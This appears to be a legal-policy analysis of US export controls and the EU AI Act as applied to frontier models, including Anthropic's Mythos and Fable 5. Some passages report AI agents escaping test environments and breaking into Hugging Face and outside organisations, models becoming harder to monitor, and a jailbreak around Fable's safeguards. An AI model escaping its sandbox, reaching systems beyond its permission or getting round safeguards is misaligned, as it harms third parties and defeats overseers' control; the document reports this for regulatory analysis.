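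The advertising company could leave the AI Act's high-risk tier by dropping a product that sorts job applicants. It had little control over its treatment under the American rule. It could ask BIS to vet it, but otherwise its treatment would change only if its government made a deal with the US government or a company from an allied country bought it.

Ranking countries makes some sense if the main danger is that chips or weights will reach a rival state. An exporter can check a customer's address and owner more easily than its plans, and a list of approved uses doesn't stop a buyer from reselling a chip. But the middle tier put NATO members together with countries that American officials had long suspected of passing goods on to China.

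### Counting a model's operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start training:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It then does about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about:

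6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

That is more than three times the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵, but a little over a third of the American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 42 trillion tokens, or train a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters on the original text. So the EU would have supervised this model once its developer placed it on the market, while the United States would have let the developer send the weights to China without a licence under 4E091.

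Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. DeepSeek-V3, the model behind DeepSeek's breakthrough of January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek said it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet the model alarmed Washington within days of the Diffusion Rule's publication.

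### The case for and against a compute threshold

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger partly because developers keep learning to get more from each operation, as the DeepSeek example shows. The same amount of training compute therefore gradually produces a more capable model. Developers can also improve a finished model with little extra training compute by training it on a stronger model's answers, or by giving it tools and more time to work on each problem.

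The compute threshold also doesn't account for what a model has learned. BIS's example of a dangerous model was one trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences, which could guide a non-expert through making a weapon. Such a specialised model can be far smaller than a general chatbot and use well under 10²⁶ operations in training, while a huge model trained on novels and film scripts would need a licence. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, told BIS in a public comment that the threshold was misguided.

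BIS claimed only that compute is a "reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model", which is not the same as its danger. But among general-purpose models built in the same period, those trained with much more compute tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm if misused.

A compute threshold appealed to lawmakers mainly for practical reasons. There was no agreed test for how dangerous a model was, and any such test could only be run once the model existed. Developers know in advance how much compute they will use because they have to pay for it. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 20,000 H100s about five months at 40 per cent of their top speed. Few organisations can afford that, so universities and small companies fall below the threshold. The threshold also suited a government whose strongest controls were on chips.

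Both laws allow for errors in their thresholds. Under the AI Act, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it. BIS let its threshold rise with the best published model, because it saw little point in requiring a licence for a closed model when anyone could download an equally capable one. Companies could also train a published model further without bringing it under the export controls, up to a limit that National Law Review puts at 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or a quarter of the operations used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher.

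BIS's adjustment removed some of the simplicity that made compute attractive. To find out whether a closed model was still on the list, a developer had to know how many operations it would take to match the best published model on "widely used benchmarks". That requires comparing capabilities, and developers can dispute which benchmarks to use. A compute threshold seems defensible as a way to choose which models an authority should examine, but it is a much weaker basis for the final decision on who may have a model.

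### The split in the EU and the objections

The rule put EU members in all three tiers. Ten were in the favoured group, and sixteen, including Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states, were in the middle group. Cyprus was in the embargoed group with China because it was still on the US list of arms-embargoed countries.

According to Gibson Dunn, the US government believed that none of the middle-tier countries had yet adopted controls on AI chips like its own. This is partly true of the EU, where each member state decides on export licences. But EU law lets companies move most dual-use goods between member states without a licence, so the US rule would have brought back a licence requirement at borders where the EU had removed one.

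Two members of the European Commission, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, objected on the day the rule came out. They said that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that all its members should be able to buy the chips without limits. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) notes that Nvidia also opposed the rule. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. The chip sellers and cloud companies had commercial reasons to object. Anthropic, which buys computing power, supported the rule and wanted a smaller allowance for unlicensed orders.

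The Biden White House defended the rule by citing much the same goal as Nvidia and Microsoft. Its *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The White House thought the United States should use its lead in chips to get security promises from other countries while it still could. Critics thought that demanding these promises would itself drive customers away.

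In 2025 Huawei could not make enough chips for China, let alone for Poland or India, so the case for the rule was stronger in the short term. The critics had a stronger point about later years, because a country planning its data centres for the next decade has reason to avoid a supplier that can cap its purchases, even if it has no other supplier yet.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The department objected that the rule burdened industry and, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule*, that it strained relations with partners it had made "second-tier".

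Lawyers later disagreed about what that announcement did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025 and concludes that a control-list entry for weights was probably not available in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes only a "non-enforcement policy".

Mayer Brown's description was the accurate one at the time, because the announcement was a press release and BIS could not repeal a regulation that way. The department's web version said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said "initiated". BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

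Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to review the press release. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 2026) concluded that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the order not to enforce the rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement.

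Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against the rule, even though BIS had told its staff to ignore it, because the government has five years to bring a case. A prosecution would have been hard to justify after the press release, but a later administration might have disagreed.

The same uncertainty caused confusion over chip sales to Chinese companies' branches abroad. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten some of the 2023 provisions on these branches, so it was unclear what still applied once BIS stopped enforcing the new text. When BIS issued its guidance on 31 May 2026, Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap (Tech Times, *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole*, 2026).

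BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips. The Diffusion Rule had been law but unenforced for eighteen months. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts: a licence exception for companies that make and store chips, and the worldwide reach of its controls over chips made abroad with American technology.

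The November rule replaces only some of what BIS removed. It restores the earlier licence requirements for chips and extends them to the five countries where BIS fears diversion, so the United States still treats countries differently. But it has no national caps, no list of eighteen favoured allies and no new control-list entry for model weights.

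## Anthropic's Mythos under the EU AI Act

In April 2026, while BIS was not enforcing its only control on model weights, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and combining them into attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations, mostly American, through Project Glasswing so that they could fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools.

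According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a May analysis by the law firm CMS, the model had apparently found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Companies have a commercial reason to call a product too powerful to sell, but tests by the British government's AI Security Institute supported the claim. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Mythos completed 22 of 32 steps on average and was the first model to finish all of them. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. By July the Chinese model Kimi K3, which anyone can download, had matched that score on what appears to be the same simulation.

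The AI Act has rules for models with dangerous abilities like these. But they apply to companies that supply a model in the EU, and it is not clear that Anthropic was doing so.

### Duties for models with systemic risk

Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, shows that the Act still presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts. It can consider how many people use the model, how autonomously it works and what tools it has. CMS saw little doubt that Mythos belongs in the class, because the Act's recitals mention offensive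 cyber capabilities as a systemic risk.

Providers of these models owe four duties beyond the documentation that every general-purpose model needs. Under the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, they must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
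- protect the model, including its weights, and the computers that hold it.

Article 55 does not specify how dangerous a model may be or which tests a provider must run. The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office, fills in much of this. Signing the Code is voluntary. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and names Meta as the most prominent company that has not signed. Meta must still comply with Article 55 but has to show this in another way, and the Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more questions.

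Under the Code, a signatory must finish a full risk assessment before placing a model on the EU market, and may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable and expects it to stay so. The signatory makes that judgement itself. The rule would still have constrained Anthropic somewhat, because the company had called general release too risky and would have had to explain to the AI Office what had changed. A company that said less about its model's abilities would find such a release easier to justify. Civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers are among those making a similar complaint in an open letter described in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They object that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those declarations, for instance on training compute and test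 results.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Anthropic announced Mythos during that year, when the AI Office could ask the company questions but could not require it to answer.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information (Article 91) | Require a provider's documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance | It must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline |
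| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model itself or through independent experts, with access to the model | The information it has is insufficient, or it is investigating systemic risks |
| Measures (Article 93) | Request compliance or risk reduction, or have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure must be necessary and appropriate |
| Fines (Article 101) | Fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently and had a chance to respond |

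The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues", and may use its formal powers when these are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to demand a model's source code and weights, access to the infrastructure that runs it, and the ability to inspect and change its state during a test. A provider may have to give evaluators every level of access that its own employees have. It may also have to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did. These rules make it hard for a provider to prepare for the test or influence it, but they also mean that the Commission could have to protect a copy of a very effective hacking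 tool.

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request steps to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model does not repeat that condition, so as written, the harsher measure has fewer requirements than the milder one. A court would probably still expect good evidence before accepting that a recall was necessary. A provider can also offer commitments to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

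In urgent cases where there is a risk of serious harm, the implementing act lets the Commission block a model from the market even before it opens proceedings, on a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the AI Act. This is the nearest European counterpart to BIS's is-informed letter, although BIS can send a letter without finding that anyone has broken a rule. The Commission's power may be open to challenge, because the implementing act is based on articles about evaluations and proceedings for fines, and Article 93, which covers taking models off the market, does not mention interim orders.

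Christoph puts the maximum fine at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives one limit, 3 per cent or €15 million, for a breach of the duties, a late or misleading answer, a refusal of access and a failure to carry out a measure under Article 93. Christoph's figures probably come from Article 99, which sets them for giving national authorities misleading information about AI systems. Under the lower limit, a company with something to hide might find it cheaper to refuse inspectors than to admit them.

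The €15 million ceiling is the higher one for a provider with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### A model kept off the EU market

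Whether the Act covered Mythos in April depends mainly on who used it and where. A company places a model on the EU market by supplying it for use there in the course of business, even if the model is free and not released to the public. One bank in Frankfurt with access through Glasswing would probably have been enough, and so might an American participant that let engineers in its Dublin office use the model. If everyone with access worked outside the EU, Anthropic had not placed Mythos on the market and owed no duties for it under Article 55.

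CMS also considers the rule on outputs used in the Union, and finds it unclear whether it would cover a model that Anthropic blocked in Europe but somebody used to hack computers there. Even if it did, the rule would not trigger the duties in Article 55, because it covers only AI systems. Read literally, the rule could also apply to an American company that repairs its browser with Mythos, since people in Europe who install the update are arguably using the model's output. It would be surprising if that brought the company under the AI Act.

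If some of the use did take place in the EU, CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exemption for research and testing before release. That seems doubtful, because the companies in Glasswing used Mythos more to fix their own products than to test it.

The Commission could perhaps have designated Mythos as a model with systemic risk without testing it. CMS expected the Commission to be cautious because designation was unlikely to be productive. Designation moves a model into a higher class but does not put it on the market. Providers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before its release, but it cannot stop the developer from finishing it.

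A clear answer would not have changed much in April. The Act's toughest measure is to remove a model from the EU market, and Anthropic had already kept Mythos from the general public everywhere. European politicians wanted access to the model because flaws in widely used operating systems affect European computers too. Article 92 would not have met that need even if it had been in force. It lets the Commission test a model to supervise its provider, but it does not entitle a European hospital to use the model to look for flaws in its own software.

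### Five months of talks over access

CMS, citing Politico, wrote in May that the EU had been largely absent from discussions about Mythos. That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and called for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access to the model. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

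Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in June, the same month a US order took two of the company's models offline. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the remaining talks concerned how to keep the access secure on the European side. This was sensible to negotiate, since an intruder at ENISA might have been able to use a model that Anthropic was keeping from the public.

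The Commission confirmed in September, five months after Anthropic's original announcement, that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because OpenAI had already released Astra and so had less to protect.

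There is little evidence for The Next Web's view that the two cases are an early example of the AI Act working as its drafters intended. Anthropic made its offer before the Commission had the power to demand access, and The Next Web calls the arrangement voluntary. The approaching deadline may still have helped, since a company that expects a legal demand in August has a reason to agree in June. The Commission has not said whether outside pressure made a difference.

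It is also unclear what ENISA can learn, because neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which configuration the agency is testing. Anthropic has separately released a restricted version, Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Without its safeguards, a model may readily write an attack it would otherwise refuse to write. If ENISA finds a serious problem, it can't order Anthropic to fix it, because the powers in Article 93 belong to the Commission.

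### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office used its new powers within a month, sending providers of general-purpose models its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Virkkunen told reporters that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In October she said the AI Office wanted to know, among other things, whether companies ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

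It asked partly because AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation had escaped from their test environment in July and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had also gained access to three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

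Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. The office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their security and risk assessment. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

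On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would say only that it was assessing the companies' replies. A case in December would come four months after the powers began. The Commission took about as long to open its first case, against X in 2023, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that none of the early cases under that law led to a fine within a year.

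The AI Office has few people for this work. Before its powers took effect, Virkkunen told Parliament that it had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36, probably for the same unit. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

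The Commission can also appoint members of the Scientific Panel to evaluate a model. According to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. Most of its members work in academia, so they can offer expertise but probably not much time.

### Models still inside the company

Both companies' models broke into other organisations during tests. The Commission's power to fine either company may therefore depend on how far the Act covers models that developers use internally.

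Constantin reports that lawyers doubt the Act extends that far, and the plainer reading of the text supports them. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. An evaluation in a closed environment is clearly testing. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the agents' escape onto a real company's servers does not meet the Act's definition of such testing, which is a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.

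The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if it began only after development ended. The Code of Practice is more explicit. Its signatories, who include both companies, promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code cannot extend the Act's scope, and Article 55 applies only to models that the Act covers.

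The word "development" makes most sense for a company that keeps working on a model after putting it on the market, so it matters which models escaped. According to Stan, one of the two in the OpenAI incident was its flagship, Sol. If OpenAI was already offering Sol in the EU, it could hardly describe the evaluation as testing before the model reached the market. OpenAI would have a much better defence for a model it had never released.

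Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes a broader argument that the Act covers many models that companies never release:

1. A company that builds an AI system for its own use in the Union "puts it into service", which brings the system under the Act.
2. To make a model useful to their staff, companies usually build it into a system with access to tools and data.
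3. Under Recital 97, a company that puts its own model into such a system has also placed the model on the market.
4. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

If that is right, a developer whose Paris staff write code with an unreleased model may have to meet every obligation in Article 55. The Act also exempts models that exist solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this exemption narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and treats product development as a separate category. On this reading, scientific research would include training a small model to study how AI systems fail, but not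 using a general-purpose model to build the next commercial one.

A developer could avoid much of this by keeping an unreleased model away from its European offices, since the argument mostly depends on use in the Union. Pistillo also accepts that testing before a company starts using a model internally arguably falls outside the Act. So even this broad reading applies better to engineers' daily use of an unreleased model than to an evaluation like the one OpenAI was running in July.

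There is a good practical case for covering such tests. The break-in did Hugging Face the same damage whether or not the models were on sale, and a developer's most capable model is often unreleased. California's law on frontier models expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use, though CMS puts the maximum fine at only $1 million per violation. The EU's lawmakers did not include a similar clause, perhaps because a product-safety law that covered every laboratory test would give the EU a say over research in California that might never lead to a product in Europe.

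Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act. The company may have thought the duty to report incidents applied, or it may only have been cautious.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. To defend a fine on that ground, the Commission would probably have to persuade the Court of Justice that the Act applies. It can ask questions without proving this, because both companies supply other models in the EU and, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, it can demand whatever it needs to check their compliance. A misleading answer carries the same maximum fine as a failure to manage the risk and would be much easier to prove.

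## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline

One evening in June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to take its two newest models off the market. The department used export-control law, even though users of those models receive only answers and never the weights. The European Commission has not yet ordered a company to take an AI model off the market.

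### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing could use it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had helped to test Fable before the release and had approved it.

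Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the matter to senior officials (Nolan, 2026, *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*). Officials were also worried about Mythos because they thought Anthropic had given it to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

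On Friday 12 June, the government and Anthropic argued by phone. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and that Anthropic had refused. A White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

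From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model to any country, or to release it to any "foreign person" anywhere. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the main clause. The EAR's definition of a foreign person excludes US citizens and permanent residents but covers, for example, a French engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Lutnick mentioned, without giving details, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, and he threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties".

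Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the following Monday, and the talks continued almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for more than a hundred American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June he withdrew the requirement for both models.

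| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US institutions, with others under discussion |

Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic accepted three conditions, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company promised to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he could bring the controls back if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

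The promise about future models went further than the letter, which had named only two. The 2018 export statute lets Commerce attach conditions to a licence, but it does not require a developer to agree protocols for models it has not built yet. Commerce got that promise by imposing a licence requirement and then dropping it. Commerce also kept some influence over Mythos after the requirement ended. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) quotes wording that frees both models from licensing, yet Anthropic kept coordinating with the government over which foreign partners could have Mythos.

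### Two accounts of the bypass

A jailbreak is a technique that gets around a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range.

The government considered this bypass very serious. Sacks said it gave Fable the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic argued in calls with the White House that other models could do the same things, but officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). They also objected to how the company had reacted, and a senior official spoke of Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

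Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, said the company had seen Fable identify a few minor software flaws that were already known. Its later account added that in one case Fable had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tried that case on eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese open-weight model, and all of them could do it.

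More than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives sided with Anthropic in an open letter. They wrote that the order had taken the best models from defenders "without any real risk to justify it", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of what the bypass produced, but most of it comes from Anthropic, and many of the executives wanted the models back for their own work. The comparison with other models covers only the results in one report, while an official would also want to know what else the technique might unlock with a little more effort. Fable's safeguards are nearly all that separates it from Mythos, which Anthropic itself considered too risky for the public, so a way around them could matter even if the first results were harmless.

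Anthropic says it had planned for minor jailbreaks by setting Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that such a jailbreak would unlock only those requests. It had also said at the release that nobody could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If any narrow jailbreak were enough to withdraw a model, no developer could sell an advanced one. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities.

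The way the dispute ended fits both accounts. Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own figures, stops the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The government can argue that its order produced the fix, while Anthropic can argue that a flaw it repaired in under three weeks did not justify a worldwide shutdown.

### The two provisions Lutnick cited

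The first provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), concerns emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, including a notice to a single company. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The section raises a procedural difficulty because it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026).

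Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but BIS does not necessarily consult them in the same way on is-informed letters (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation fits the second provision, which mentions no other department, but does not address the members' question about the first.

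The second provision, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia and Venezuela, as well as embargoed states such as Iran.

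A requirement covering every export of a model to anyone abroad is hard to describe as one for specific exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that BIS normally uses these letters for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis to fear diversion, but finds no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

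The government could reasonably reply that a rule limited to Russia would be easy to evade, because a Russian intelligence officer can open an account from Oslo under a false name. Section 744.22 also covers the listed countries' intelligence services wherever they are. But nationality is a poor basis for a rule meant to stop people who use false identities, because the same officer could pretend to be an American, and the letter allowed Americans to use both models without a licence.

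Applying for a licence would not have helped Anthropic much either. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial, and the applicant must include everything it knows about the military-intelligence use or user. Anthropic would presumably have had no such information about a hospital in Norway.

### Is a model "technology"?

Whether the models count as software or technology matters most for foreigners inside the United States. Section 744.22 covers any item subject to the EAR, including unlisted software, so Commerce could restrict shipping the models abroad either way. A deemed export, however, must involve technology or source code. Unless the models counted as one of these, Commerce could not use the deemed-export rule to block access for the French engineer in San Francisco.

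The 2018 statute defines technology as information "necessary" for the development, production or use of an item, while the EAR use the word "required". Model weights can plausibly meet this definition, and BIS classified them as technology in its short-lived control-list entry of 2025. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls them the cleanest fit for export control.

Lutnick's letter, though, applied to the "Claude Mythos 5 Model" and the "Claude Fable 5 Model" without mentioning weights. Mayer Brown believes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology also requires that the information help someone develop, produce or use a second item, and Lutnick did not identify one. The definition does include the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, long before anyone sold access to a language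 model.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software because Fable was so widely available, but this argument looks weak. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), an item is published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Anthropic had offered Fable to hundreds of millions of people, but they could not download it or share copies.

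### Is a reply a "release"?

Suppose a designer in Toronto asks Fable to shorten an email. The model runs on a server in the United States, and she gets back three sentences. If Anthropic has exported anything to Canada, it is either the model, because she has used it, or the three sentences.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had considered similar questions about cloud computing in an advisory opinion. It reasoned that renting out computing power is not an export because the provider does not send the user any commodity, software or technology. If the customer's results were controlled and left the country, the provider would not normally be their exporter. The bureau added that providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

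A second opinion, in 2011, dealt with foreign IT staff. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) summarised it as meaning that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators merely because customers had stored controlled data on its machines. Another firm, Nixon Peabody (2011), warned that the two opinions covered only a limited range of situations and left users with most of the compliance burden.

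The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), is the closest to Fable's case. A company planned to let customers abroad use programs on its American servers without downloading them. BIS found "no export of software", even though the company supplied the program as well as the computers, but said in the same sentence that "there may be export of technology in this context". It did not explain what that technology might be.

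According to Hughes Hubbard, the 2016 rule treats technology or source code as released only if someone actually reveals controlled information, so briefly seeing an item or having theoretical access to it is not necessarily enough. Fable's users see neither its weights nor its source code. Under BIS's guidance, the designer in Toronto has therefore probably not received the model.

Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. Legislators would have little reason to add a power that BIS already had. This is only modest evidence on its own, since legislators sometimes pass a bill to settle a doubt and the House cannot make law by itself. But BIS also left the definition of an export unchanged in November 2026, when it restricted Chinese companies' use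 of rented chips.

### Answers as controlled technology

The government could argue that the earlier opinions rest on different facts. In the 2009 case, customers ran set programs on their own data, and the provider could not see what they were doing. Anthropic built the model that composes the answer, runs filters over the conversation and keeps Fable customers' data for thirty days, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it only rents out a machine. The opinions also state that different facts may lead to a different result.

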